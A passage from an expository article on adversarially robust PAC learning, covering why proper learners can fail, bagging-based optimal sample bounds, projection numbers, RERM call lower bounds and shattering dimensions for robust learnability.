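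Improper learners can avoid the factor. Montasser removed it for the realizable setting in August 2026 with a majority vote over hypotheses that RERM returns on random resamples of the training set. The vote needs on the order of d\* calls to RERM, while the uniform convergence approach needs one. Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic bound doesn't contain k either. The table gives the leading terms and omits constants and the terms in δ.

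| Learner | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| RERM, 2018 analysis | – | d k log k / ε² |
| Improper vote, 2019 | d log k / ε, times logarithmic factors | d log k / ε², times logarithmic factors |
| RERM, counting argument | d log k · log(1/ε) / ε | d log k / ε² |
| Improper votes, 2026 | d / ε | d / ε² |

The counting argument does not improve the bound for the original game, in which the learner competes with the best mixture and the loss is a share of votes. Attias gives a bound of roughly dk/ε² for this game and leaves open whether d log k/ε² is enough.

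### What a finite dimension guarantees

Uniform convergence applies to every hypothesis in H, not just the one RERM returns. If robust training error and robust risk differ by at most 0.02 throughout H, then any classifier in H with a robust training error of 0.05 has a robust risk of at most 0.07, regardless of how it was trained. Uniform convergence doesn't guarantee that H contains a classifier with low robust error, or that an algorithm can find one in a reasonable time.

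If v is infinite, some version of RERM fails even in the realizable setting. For any n, there are 2n labelled examples on which the hypotheses produce every pattern of robust errors. Under the uniform distribution on these examples, the problem is realizable because some hypothesis is robustly correct on all of them. A sample of size n misses at least half of the examples, and some hypothesis is robustly correct on every sampled example but makes a robust error on every unseen one. RERM may choose this hypothesis because its robust training error is zero, but its robust risk is at least 1/2. RERM therefore works under every tie-breaking rule exactly when v is finite.

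Other learning methods may still work, and they may need far fewer examples than v suggests. In the grid class, every hypothesis makes a robust error on every positive example, so the hypotheses' robust risks differ only because of negative examples near their positive points. A learner can pick the positive point at random from a large enough region of the grid. Whatever the distribution, few examples are likely to lie near that point, so the learner comes within ε of the lowest robust risk in H without seeing any data. This learner is proper, and it succeeds even though v grows with p.

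Improper learners need only a finite d, and Montasser and colleagues constructed classes with d = 1 and v as large as they liked.

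## Why can a learner confined to its own hypothesis class fail?

The grid class has a proper learner that succeeds for every v, but Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that for some problems no proper learner works. They constructed a class H of VC dimension at most 1 and a perturbation map U such that, for every proper learner and every sample size, there is a realizable distribution on which the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

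The theorem covers RERM with any tie-breaking rule, RERM with a complexity penalty, and any method that minimises a surrogate loss over H, because they all return a member of H. ERM does not fail this way in ordinary learning, where it needs at most an extra factor of log(1/ε).

### Private points

Let x₁, …, x_m be points on a line, far enough apart that the intervals U(x₁), …, U(x_m) of radius r around them don't overlap. For each string b of m bits, there is a hypothesis h_b that outputs −1 at a few private points and +1 everywhere else. It has one private point in U(x_i) if the i-th bit of b is 1, and none there if the bit is 0. No two hypotheses share a private point, and no x_i is a private point. These choices are possible because each interval contains infinitely many points.

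The table shows the case m = 2 with r = 1, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10. The private points are 0.3, 0.6, 10.3 and 10.6.

| | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.6 | Robust errors on (0, +1) and (10, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | + | + | + | + | + | + | neither |
| h₁₀ | + | − | + | + | + | + | first only |
| h₀₁ | + | + | + | + | − | + | second only |
| h₁₁ | + | + | − | + | + | − | both |

The last column contains all four error patterns, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples and v is at least 2. But H shatters no pair of points. The points 0.6 and 10.6 always receive the same label because they belong to the same hypothesis. Two private points of different hypotheses never both receive −1, and every other point always receives +1. The same argument works for any m, so d = 1 while v ≥ m. For m = 3, there are eight hypotheses and twelve private points, four in each interval.

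### Why m examples are not enough

A proper learner can still succeed on these examples by always returning h₀₀, which has no private points. Montasser and colleagues therefore start with 3m points and keep only the hypotheses that have private points in exactly m of the 3m intervals. Each remaining hypothesis makes a robust error on m of the positive examples (x_i, +1) and is robustly correct on the other 2m. The data distribution is uniform over 2m of these examples, and the learner doesn't know which 2m. The problem is realizable because some hypothesis has its private points in the m intervals whose examples have zero probability.

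With m = 1, there are three points and three hypotheses, and h_i has its private point in U(x_i). If the learner sees the single example x₁, it should avoid h₁, which makes a robust error there. If the distribution's other point is x₂, then h₃ has zero robust risk and h₂ has a robust risk of 1/2. If the other point is x₃, the values swap. The learner cannot tell from x₁ which hypothesis is better, so its robust risk averages 1/4 over the two cases.

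The general proof uses the same idea, with a distribution that is uniform over 2m points chosen at random from 3m. Suppose a sample of m examples contains s different points. Given the sample, each unseen point belongs to the distribution with probability (2m − s)/(3m − s), which is at least 1/2 because s ≤ m. The learner must return a hypothesis that makes robust errors on m of the 3m points. On average, at least m/2 of these belong to the distribution, so the average robust risk is at least 1/4. Some fixed choice of the 2m points must therefore give an average risk of at least 1/4 over samples. If the risk for that choice exceeds 1/8 with probability q, its average is at most q + (1 − q)/8, so q ≥ 1/7.

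### Joining the blocks

A single such class guarantees failure only for learners that see at most m examples. The class is finite, so RERM succeeds with a larger sample. For m = 10, the class has 30,045,015 hypotheses, and no proper learner can guarantee a robust risk of at most 1/8 with probability above 6/7 from 10 examples. With 154 examples, RERM achieves this risk with probability at least 6/7, by the standard bound for finite classes.

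To rule out every sample size with a single class, Montasser and colleagues build one block for each m = 1, 2, 3, …. Block m has its own hypotheses and its own 3m points, called centres. All the intervals are disjoint, both within and across blocks. Each hypothesis also outputs −1 at the centres of every other block, so a learner gains nothing by returning a hypothesis from the wrong block, which would misclassify every example.

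The VC dimension of the combined class is still 1, because every pair of points has at least one labelling that no hypothesis produces:

| Pair of points | A labelling that never occurs |
|---|---|
| Two centres in the same block | one +, one − |
| Two centres in different blocks | both + |
| Two private points of the same hypothesis | one +, one − |
| Two private points of different hypotheses | both − |
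| A centre and a private point in the same block | both − |
| A centre and a private point in different blocks | centre +, private point − |
| Any other point, paired with anything | any labelling in which that point is − |

For any sample size m, the hard distribution now comes from block m. PAC learning requires a sample size, fixed in advance, that works for every distribution, so the number of examples that a proper learner needs is infinite. On any one hard distribution, however, RERM would return a hypothesis with zero robust risk once the sample contained all 2m points.

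### What the training data leave out

Within a block, every hypothesis labels every centre correctly and so has zero ordinary risk. Ordinary learning therefore needs data only to find the right block. The learner can check for robust errors on the examples it has seen, but it can't tell which unseen centres the distribution will produce, so it can't tell which private points the adversary will be able to reach.

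Uniform convergence fails for the same reason. For every sample size, there is a distribution on which some hypothesis has zero robust training error but a robust risk of 1/2. In ordinary learning, the Sauer–Shelah lemma rules this out when the VC dimension d is finite, because the loss on each example depends on the hypothesis's value at only one point. The robust loss depends on its values throughout the perturbation set U(x), and the lemma gives no bound when U(x) is infinite.

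An improper learner can solve the hard problems easily, since the classifier that always outputs +1 has zero robust risk on all of them. A majority vote among any three hypotheses from the right block also has zero robust risk, because no two of them are wrong at the same point in the block's intervals. The voting learners of 2026 succeed for every class with finite VC dimension.

### Conditions for proper learning

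The hypotheses in this construction are artificial. Each is wrong at isolated points along the line, and nobody would use such a class for images. The perturbation sets, however, are as simple as possible. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, by Hassan Ashtiani, Vinayak Pathak and Ruth Urner, attributes the failure to the combination of H and U.

Their sufficient condition for proper learning is that d and w are both finite, where w is the VC dimension of the collection of margin regions. The margin region of h is the set of inputs x for which h changes its label somewhere in U(x). If U(x) always contains x, a counting argument bounds v by order D log D, where D = d + w, and RERM learns H robustly, even in the agnostic setting, from a sample of order

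(D log D + log(1/δ)) / ε².

The class with private points doesn't satisfy this condition. A centre lies in the margin region of a hypothesis from its own block exactly when that hypothesis has a private point nearby. The regions in block m therefore shatter any m of its centres, so w is infinite. Ashtiani and colleagues believe that w is finite for most natural classes and perturbation maps, as it is for halfspaces with norm balls. This is a judgement about typical cases, so w has to be bounded separately for each new class.

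The boundary volume of h is the probability of its margin region. If the learner knew every boundary volume exactly, it could learn properly in the realizable setting even with infinite w. It would discard every hypothesis with a positive boundary volume, then return any remaining one that makes no ordinary errors on the training set. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes (d + log(1/δ))/ε labelled examples. Unlabelled data can't always replace this knowledge. In the hard problems above, every label is +1, so unlabelled inputs are as informative as labelled ones, and no fixed number of either is enough.

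In the agnostic setting, a proper learner can fail to find the best hypothesis even if it knows the ordinary risk and boundary volume of every hypothesis. The 2020 paper proves this with two hypotheses on seven points and two possible distributions. Under both distributions, each hypothesis has an ordinary risk of 1/3 and a boundary volume of 1/3. Its robust risk also depends on the overlap between the inputs it mislabels and the inputs near which it changes its label, because an input in both sets is counted only once. Under one distribution, the two sets coincide for the first hypothesis, whose robust risk is 1/3, and overlap only partly for the second, whose robust risk is 1/2. Under the other distribution, the robust risks are swapped, so the learner can't tell from the ordinary risks and boundary volumes which hypothesis is better.

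Other conditions restrict only U or only H. If every U(x) contains at most k points, v is at most of order d log k, so RERM works for every class with finite d. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) uses the same argument for a probabilistic version of the robust loss. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that proper learning is possible in the realizable setting for any U if H has a finite projection number, which measures how closely a single hypothesis can match a majority vote.

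Proper learning can fail even when U is restricted to familiar shapes. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) proves this for Euclidean balls in any dimension, with d = 1, even if the learner has to compete only with the best robust risk at a slightly larger radius. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the same gap between proper and improper learners exists for neural networks of a given architecture, perhaps with bounded weights.

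### Regression and convex classes

Proper learning is possible much more often when hypotheses output numbers instead of labels. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability of Real-Valued Functions* (Attias and Hanneke, 2022) studies hypotheses with values between 0 and 1. For a fixed q ≥ 1, the robust loss on an example (x, y) is the largest value of |h(z) − y|^q over all z in U(x).

The fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension here. H shatters a set of points at scale γ if we can give each point a reference value such that, for every way of labeling the points "above" or "below", some hypothesis is at least γ above the reference value at each point labeled "above" and at least γ below it at each point labeled "below". Let f be the size of the largest such set at a scale proportional to ε/q, and let f\* be the dual quantity, with points and hypotheses swapped. Attias and Hanneke proved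 that if a class has finite fat-shattering dimension at every scale, it is robustly learnable for every U with x in U(x).

The paper's first learner runs RERM on the whole sample and records the loss on each example as that example's target. It then trains a series of hypotheses on small subsets of the sample, after each round giving more weight to the perturbed points where the latest hypothesis missed its target, and outputs the average of all the hypotheses. The separate targets are necessary because a real-valued hypothesis can spread its error evenly over the sample, in which case changing the weights doesn't force the next hypothesis to improve.

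Because |h(z) − y|^q is a convex function of h(z), the loss of the average prediction at any point is at most the average of the individual losses. The average of good hypotheses is therefore also good. If H is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, the output belongs to H and the learner is proper. It needs a sample of order

f³f\* / ε⁵ + log(1/δ) / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. A second learner reduces the first term to f·f\*/ε² by using weaker hypotheses and outputting their median. But the median of functions in a convex class may lie outside the class, so this learner is improper.

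Attias and Hanneke also considered a loss that counts the examples on which the error reaches a cut-off η somewhere in U(x). They compare the learner at a slightly larger cut-off, η + β, with the best hypothesis in H at η. The leading terms are f·f\*/ε in the realizable setting and f·f\*/ε² in the agnostic setting, with f and f\* measured at a scale proportional to β.

The class with private points shows why convexity matters. If its hypotheses output 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, it is a non-convex regression class that no proper learner can learn robustly. Suppose the learner may also output averages of hypotheses. At any point in a block's intervals, at most one of the block's hypotheses outputs 0, so the average of N of them is at least 1 − 1/N. With q = 1, this average has robust loss at most 1/N on the hard distributions. In a large block, one example is enough to make this loss small,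 because the learner can identify the block from it. A class of binary classifiers can't be convex unless it has only one member, because wherever two classifiers disagree, their average is not a label.

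## How many examples does robust learning need in the worst case?

In the class with private points, a majority vote among any three hypotheses from the right block has zero robust risk, because the three make their mistakes in different places. In other classes the voters may share mistakes, so a learner has to find voters such that, for almost every x, most of them are right at each z in U(x). The worst-case number of examples this takes has been known up to constant factors since September 2026. For every class of VC dimension d and every perturbation map U, on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples suffice in the realizable setting and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. These are the same rates as for ordinary learning, and no smaller bound can hold for every U, because U(x) may contain only x, in which case robust learning is ordinary learning. A particular U may need far fewer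 examples. On some distributions robustness needs many more examples than ordinary accuracy does, though never more than these rates.

### Boosting and compression

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues gave the first learner that works for every class with finite d. It uses boosting, which chooses voters one after another and gives more weight to the points that earlier ones got wrong. Boosting needs a finite list of points to weight, but U(x) may be infinite, and most of the construction deals with this mismatch.

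The learner runs RERM on every subset of the training set of a fixed size of order d, which produces a finite pool of hypotheses. It then inflates the training set by replacing each example (x, y) with all the pairs (z, y) for z in U(x). If every hypothesis in the pool is either right on both of two pairs or wrong on both, the learner keeps only one of them. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, applied with points and hypotheses swapped, shows that at most roughly (n/d)^(d·d\*) pairs remain.

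However the boosting algorithm weights these pairs, some hypothesis in the pool has a weighted error below 1/3. This is because, by ordinary PAC learning, there is a set of order d pairs such that any hypothesis in H that fits them all has a weighted error below 1/3. Each of those pairs is a perturbation of a training example, so running RERM on those training examples gives a hypothesis that fits them all. After enough rounds of boosting, at least 5/9 of the votes are correct at every z in U(x) for every training example. Randomly selecting order d\* of the voters changes the share of correct votes at each z by less than 1/18, so more than half of the votes are still correct at every z.

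The vote now has no robust errors on the training set, but RERM can achieve that too, and the hard problems for proper learners show that it isn't enough. What the vote has in addition is a short description. Order d training examples determine each voter, so some number k of training examples, of order d·d\*, determines the whole vote. For any fixed choice of those k examples, the other n − k serve as fresh test data, and a classifier with robust risk above ε passes all n − k tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−k). There are at most n^k choices. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust risk is therefore at most

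(k ln n + ln(1/δ)) / (n − k),

and the learner needs a sample of order

(d·d\* log(d·d\*/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε.

The product d·d\* can be large because d\* can be exponential in d. When d = 10, the product can reach 20,470, but for halfspaces it is only 100.

Montasser and colleagues asked whether the exponential dependence on d could become linear, and suggested trying bagging, a form of improper learning. Three years later, in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) gave a learner that is close to optimal for each pair of H and U. They conjectured that it needs on the order of d examples in the worst case over U, but the best general bound they could prove was still exponential in d.

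### Voting over random parts of the sample

Bagging, which Leo Breiman published in 1996, trains the same algorithm on many random resamples of the training set and lets the resulting classifiers vote. In August 2026 Montasser proved that bagging RERM reaches the ordinary rate in the realizable setting. To train each classifier, the learner picks a random length t between n/4 and n − 1, draws a sample of t examples with replacement from the first t training examples, and runs RERM on that sample.

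Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same rate a month later, using a method they call binomial bagging. Each voter is the RERM hypothesis for a random subsample that includes each example with probability 1/2. In the idealised version, all 2^n subsets of the sample vote. Both papers disclose that AI models helped develop the ideas behind the proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri name ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5, and Montasser names ChatGPT Pro and Codex.

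### At most 60d left-out errors

The core of Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof is a deterministic statement about a fixed sample of n examples on which some hypothesis in H makes no robust errors. Each example i is removed in turn, and a vote is taken over all 2^(n−1) subsets of the remaining examples. If the vote makes a robust error on example i, this counts as a left-out error. Over all n choices of i, there are at most 60d left-out errors, for any n and U.

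For a simple case of the argument, take the private points and suppose all the examples come from one block. If the vote without example i is wrong at some z in U(x_i), then z is a private point of a single hypothesis. RERM must have returned that hypothesis on at least half of the subsets that omit i, which is at least a quarter of all subsets. At most four hypotheses can each be returned that often. RERM never returns a hypothesis that makes a robust error on an example in the subset it was given, so a hypothesis with robust errors on s of the examples can come only from subsets that omit all s. These make up a fraction 2^(−s) of all subsets, which must be at least a quarter, so s is at most 2. Four hypotheses with at most two errors each give at most eight left-out errors.

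For a general class, let q be the number of left-out errors. For each such error i, fix a witness z_i in U(x_i) at which the vote without example i is wrong. As before, at least a quarter of all subsets yield a hypothesis that is wrong at z_i. Averaged over all subsets, the number of witnesses at which the hypothesis is wrong is therefore at least q/4.

Let g be the share of subsets whose hypothesis is wrong at q/5 or more of the witnesses. The hypotheses are then wrong at an average of at most gq + (1 − g)q/5 witnesses, which can reach q/4 only if g is at least 1/16.

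The next step counts patterns. The witnesses are q fixed points, so by the Sauer–Shelah lemma the hypotheses in H produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of right and wrong answers on them, if q ≥ d. Some single pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from at least a fraction

1 / (16(eq/d)^d)

of all subsets. But a subset that contains example i returns a hypothesis that is right on the whole of U(x_i), including z_i. Every subset behind this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do so. Together, the two fractions give

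2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q.

The proof uses the VC dimension d only at the q witnesses, so it avoids the robust loss class, whose VC dimension v may be infinite. The adversary can defeat the vote only if half of the voters are wrong at the same z_i, and d limits how often that can happen.

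### From left-out examples to new ones

Suppose we draw n + 1 examples and train the vote on the first n. The last example is as likely as any other to be a left-out error, so the chance that it is one is at most 60d/(n + 1). The expected robust risk of the vote is therefore also at most 60d/(n + 1). With d = 10, this bound falls to 0.05 at about 12,000 examples.

In ordinary learning, a leave-one-out argument shows that a 1994 algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth has expected risk at most d/n. The algorithm predicts the label of a test point from a graph whose vertices are the possible labellings of the training points and the test point together. Montasser and colleagues explained in 2022 why this approach fails in robust learning. The algorithm sees the altered input z instead of x, and z does not come from the training distribution. The algorithm would also build a different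 graph for each z in U(x), and might give two such inputs different labels. Bagging avoids both problems because the learner fixes the whole classifier before the adversary chooses z, and the argument treats only the unaltered examples as interchangeable.

A bound on expected risk is weaker than a PAC guarantee. Markov's inequality converts the bound into a PAC guarantee, but the resulting sample size grows as 1/δ. To reduce this to log(1/δ), both 2026 proofs adapt a method that Ishaq Aden-Ali and three colleagues developed for ordinary learning in 2023. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, the learner trains a voting classifier on the first t examples for every t from n/4 to n − 1, then takes the majority vote of these classifiers.

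The vote trained on the first t examples has not seen example t + 1, so its robust loss on that example is an unbiased estimate of its robust risk. Any of the first t + 1 examples was equally likely to come last, so the expected loss is also the average leave-one-out error over these examples, which is at most 60d/(t + 1). Applying concentration inequalities to both facts shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average robust risk of the votes is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. Where the final majority is wrong, at least half of the votes are wrong too, so its robust risk is at most twice this average.

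If U(x) contains only x, the same argument is a short proof of the optimal rate for ordinary learning.

### Making the adversary choose first

Montasser's proof compares two quantities. Let f_S be the hypothesis that RERM returns on a sample S, and let z range over U(x):

single hypothesis: E_(x,y) E_S sup_z 1[f_S(z) ≠ y]
many hypotheses: E_(x,y) sup_z Pr_S[f_S(z) ≠ y]

The first line is the expected robust risk of RERM, where the adversary picks z after seeing f_S. On a suitable distribution, the private points keep this risk above a constant for every sample size. The second line swaps the supremum and the expectation over S, so the adversary must pick one z against all the hypotheses that RERM might return. A private point is a weak choice there because it defeats only one of them.

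To bound the second quantity, suppose the adversary uses a fixed rule φ that assigns to each x a single point φ(x) in U(x). The problem is then ordinary learning on the inputs φ(x). The VC dimension is still at most d, and RERM makes no errors at these points on the training set, so the ordinary bound applies. This bound is the same for every φ, including the rule that picks, for each x, the z in U(x) that the largest share of RERM hypotheses get wrong. The second quantity is therefore of order d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. For thresholds, shifting the examples by r was also a fixed rule, and it was the worst one for every hypothesis.

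Montasser removes the logarithmic factor by using a result from recent work on ordinary majority votes of three classifiers to bound the average of the squared probability. The probability that some z in U(x) is misclassified by at least a fraction θ of the hypotheses is then at most of order d/(θ²n).

The last step uses the training set itself as the distribution. A bootstrap sample of n − 1 draws from n examples misses any given example with probability at least 1/e, and RERM is always right on the examples in its sample. So for any point z in U(x_i), the share of hypotheses that are wrong at z among bootstrap samples that miss example i is at most e times the share among all bootstrap samples. The number of left-out errors is therefore again of order d.

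### When no hypothesis is perfect

In the agnostic setting, RERM may make robust errors on its own training examples, so the counting argument fails. The 2019 paper by Montasser and colleagues has a general way around this, adapted from earlier work on ordinary learning by David, Moran and Yehudayoff. The learner runs RERM once and discards the examples on which the returned hypothesis makes robust errors. The remaining examples are realizable. The learner then boosts a realizable learner on them, asking it only for a robust risk of 1/3 with probability 2/3. After order log n rounds, the boosted vote is robustly correct on every remaining example, so it has no more robust training errors than the best hypothesis in H. If the realizable learner needs M examples for its modest task, then order M log n examples determine the vote, and a compression argument gives a sample size of order

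(M log²(M/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε².

With the 2019 learner, M was of order d·d\* log(d·d\*). Montasser substitutes the bagging learner, which lowers M to order d. The robust risk is then within order

√((d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n)

of the lowest in H.

Hanneke and Shaeiri remove the logarithms by a different route. Let L be the lowest robust risk in H and let D = d + log(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner has a robust risk of at most

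L + C(√(LD/n) + D/n)

for a constant C. This contains both classical rates. If L = 0, the excess is of order D/n, and if L is large, it is of order √(D/n). In between, a small L saves a lot of data. To come within 0.01 of L = 0.01, the learner needs of order 100D examples, whereas the general agnostic rate asks for 10,000D.

A plain majority vote can't achieve this. Among the voters from subsets that omit example i, let p_i be the largest share that are wrong at any one point of U(x_i). The vote fails on example i when p_i reaches 1/2, so the number of failures can be as high as twice the sum of the p_i, and the bound would be 2L instead of L. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the share of votes for +1 as a score and let the learner choose the cut-off. A random cut-off between 0 and 1 fails on example i with probability exactly p_i, so some cut-off makes no more errors than the sum of the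 p_i. The learner builds the scores from the first two-thirds of the sample and uses the last third to find the cut-off with the fewest robust errors, a threshold problem of VC dimension 1.

The remaining step is to bound the sum of the p_i. On the examples in a subset, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best hypothesis for the full sample does. Each example is equally likely to be in or out of the subset, so the errors at the witnesses of omitted examples can exceed those at the witnesses of included ones only to the extent that hypotheses in H can match random signs on the witnesses, which is of order √(dn). The sum of the p_i is therefore at most the smallest possible number of robust training errors plus a term of order √(dn). This alone would give the general agnostic rate. To get the sharper bound, the proof subtracts a small α from each p_i and sums only the positive remainders,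 which replaces √(dn) with d/α.

### Replacing the vote with one hypothesis

A majority vote of hypotheses in H usually lies outside H, but in some classes a single hypothesis in H can stand in for it. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, measure this with the projection number. It is the smallest integer k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of hypotheses in H, some hypothesis in H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of them dissent.

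For thresholds, k = 2 because the median threshold agrees with every strict majority. The majority vote of the intervals [0, 10], [0, 2] and [8, 10] includes 1 and 9 but not 5, so no single interval matches it at all three points. At each of these points, only one of the three intervals disagrees with the majority, so k must be at least 3 for intervals.

The dual Helly number helps to show when the projection number is finite. Bousquet and colleagues define it as the smallest k such that any set of labelled points that no hypothesis in H fits has a subset of at most k points that no hypothesis fits. They name it after Eduard Helly's theorem on intersections of convex sets. Suppose a collection of hypotheses from H votes on the label of each point, and fewer than 1/k of them dissent from the majority at each point in some set. At any k points in this set, the dissenters together can't make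 up the whole collection, so at least one hypothesis agrees with the majority at all k. By the definition of k, some hypothesis in H then fits the majority labels on the whole set. The projection number is therefore at most the dual Helly number.

For ordinary learning, Bousquet and colleagues gave a proper learner that needs a sample of order k²(d log k + log(1/δ))/ε. Hanneke and Shaeiri improve this to

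(kd log k + log(1/δ)) / ε

and extend it to robust learning for every U. Their learner runs binomial bagging and then replaces the vote with the hypothesis that the projection number guarantees. If this hypothesis is wrong at a witness z_i, at least a fraction 1/k of the voters without example i must be wrong there, or else it would have agreed with a correct majority. The counting argument then works with 1/k in place of 1/2, and gives a left-out bound of order kd log k. A majority over different values of t would leave H again, so the learner tests order log(1/δ) of the proper hypotheses on held-out examples and keeps the best one.

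In the class with private points, k is infinite. The majority vote of the N hypotheses in a block is +1 at every private point in the block, and only one of the N disagrees at each point. Every hypothesis from the block disagrees with the majority at its own private points, and every hypothesis from another block disagrees with it at the centres. So k is at least N, which is unbounded across blocks. In ordinary learning, an infinite k increases the number of examples a proper learner needs by at most a factor of log(1/ε), but in this robust problem, where k is also infinite, proper learning fails completely.

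### The cost in RERM calls

The rates above no longer depend on d\*, but the amount of computation these learners need, measured in calls to RERM, now does.

| Learner | Examples, realizable | RERM calls |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting and compression, 2019 | d·d\*/ε, times a logarithmic factor | n^d |
| Montasser, bootstrap samples | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | d\* + log(1/δ) |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, all subsets | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | 2^n |
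| Hanneke and Shaeiri, random subsets | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | n(d\* + log(n/δ)) |

The entries omit constant factors. With n = 10,000 and d = 10, the 2019 learner makes on the order of 10^40 calls and takes another n^(d·d\*) steps to maintain the boosting weights. The bagging learners can also make their calls in parallel, whereas boosting rounds must run one after another.

A random sample of order d\* voters is enough because it keeps every vote share within 1/4 of its value in the full vote. The smaller vote can then be wrong only at points where at least a quarter of the voters in the full vote are wrong, and the left-out argument still limits the number of such examples to order d. Hanneke and Shaeiri need this many voters for each value of t. Montasser draws a new t for every voter, which avoids the extra factor of n.

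Ordinary learning needs far fewer calls. A majority vote of three ERM classifiers, trained on independent samples, achieves the optimal rate. Montasser proved that no similar result is possible for robust learning if the learner can access H only through RERM. For every d and every sample size n, there is a family of classes with VC dimension d and d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1 that is hard for any learner making at most d\* − 1 calls. Even if the learner is improper and randomised, its robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 for some class in the family and some realizable distribution. For d = 10, 2,046 calls are not enough, and more data doesn't help, because a harder family exists for each larger n.

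The case d = 1, where d\* = 3, shows how two calls to RERM fail. Every point that the adversary can present has a default label, and at most one hypothesis in the class labels it differently. For an example with label y, U(x) contains points whose default label is y. The hypotheses that label these points differently come from a random set that includes almost every hypothesis but never the target, the only hypothesis with zero robust risk. The class is so much larger than the sample that many wrong hypotheses still make no robust errors on the training set, and the chance that RERM returns the target is less than one in a thousand.

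Suppose the two calls return h₁ and h₂. The class then has two points, u and v, with these labels:

| | h₁ | h₂ | Every other hypothesis, including the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | − | + | + |
| v | − | + | − |

The points u and v have opposite correct labels, but the learner can't tell them apart using h₁ and h₂. The adversary presents u when the label is +1 and v when it is −1. The learner doesn't know which of the two points is u, and Montasser calls this unknown the orientation. To keep the learner from finding out the orientation during training, the input space consists of many blocks, each a copy of the same set of points in a secret random order. The test example almost always comes from a block that the training set missed. Whatever labels the learner gives the two points, it is wrong in exactly two of the four equally likely combinations of orientation and label.

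RERM often has many hypotheses to choose from, so its choice might leak information about the secret orders. But the few hypotheses it returns can carry only a limited amount of information, and there are so many blocks that the average block's orientation remains almost perfectly random. The learner's expected robust risk is therefore above 0.49.

A third hypothesis would break the tie because it outputs +1 at u and −1 at v, so the majority of the three is right at both points. For general d, up to B = 2^d − 1 hypotheses differ from the default label at each point. The adversary can split 2B returned hypotheses into two groups of B and repeat the same construction, but among 2B + 1 = d\* different hypotheses, the default label always has a majority.

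This limit applies to learners that treat H as a black box, and it is severe only when d\* is much larger than d. For halfspaces, order d calls to RERM suffice, but each call may still be intractable because the bound covers only the number of calls. By Montasser's theorem, robust learning is efficient in the realizable setting when RERM has an efficient algorithm and d\* is polynomial in d. Experiments are needed to determine whether a vote among adversarially trained networks helps.

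## What decides whether a class is learnable against a given adversary?

A finite VC dimension d guarantees that a class is robustly learnable for every perturbation map U. A finite d isn't necessary, though, because a strong adversary can make most of the functions in a class useless. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues gave an extreme example. H contains every function from an infinite input space to {+1, −1}, so d is infinite, and the adversary can replace any input with any other. A function that outputs both labels somewhere has a robust risk of 1, since the adversary can always present an input it gets wrong. Only the two constant functions can do better. In the realizable setting a single example shows which constant to output, and in the agnostic setting the learner only has to estimate which label is more common.

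Their 2022 paper gives a more natural example. The inputs have infinitely many features, H contains every halfspace whose boundary passes through the origin, and the adversary can change every feature except the first s. Here d is again infinite, but any halfspace that gives weight to an unprotected feature has a robust risk of essentially 1, so the learner can drop those features and learn a halfspace on the remaining s. For fixed ε and δ, this takes on the order of s examples.

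RERM works in both examples because their adversarial VC dimension v is finite. But v doesn't determine learnability either, because the class with private points is learnable even though its v is infinite.

### Shattering whole perturbation sets

The whole-set shattering dimension adapts shattering to count only robust hypotheses. It is the largest m for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_m such that, for every way of labelling them, some hypothesis in H gives the chosen label of each x_i to the whole of U(x_i). When H is the class of halfspaces and each U(x) is a Euclidean ball of radius r, this dimension equals the fat-shattering dimension at scale r. If the whole-set shattering dimension is infinite, H isn't robustly learnable, by the same argument as for ordinary shattering.

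A small value of the dimension does not guarantee that a class is learnable. Montasser and colleagues constructed an unlearnable class with dimension 0, using pairs of closed balls that touch at one point. The same idea works with whole numbers. The inputs are 0, 1, 2, then 10, 11, 12, then 20, 21, 22 and so on, and the adversary can move an input by at most 1. Every hypothesis outputs +1 at the first number of each triple and −1 at the last, and H contains a hypothesis for every way of labelling the middle numbers.

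| | 0 | 1 | 2 | Robust error on (0, +1) | Robust error on (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses with + at 1 | + | + | − | no | yes |
| Hypotheses with − at 1 | + | − | − | yes | no |

Because 0 is always positive and 2 is always negative, no perturbation set can receive both labels in full, so the whole-set shattering dimension is 0. But the correct label for an altered input of 1 is +1 if it came from 0 and −1 if it came from 2. Suppose a coin toss for each of 2n triples decides whether the data contain the first number or the last, and the distribution is uniform over the 2n chosen examples. Every such distribution is realizable. A sample of n examples misses at least half of the triples, and the learner can only guess the label of the middle number in each triple it misses. Its expected robust risk is therefore at least 1/4 for every n.

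We can also describe the failure using partial concept classes, which other researchers have studied in their own right. If we call a hypothesis undefined at x whenever it outputs both labels in U(x), H becomes a partial concept class, and the whole-set shattering dimension is its VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a learner for partial classes guarantees few errors on inputs drawn from the distribution, but not on their perturbations. With the triples, a learner needs no data to be accurate on unperturbed inputs, because their labels never vary.

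### The robust shattering dimension

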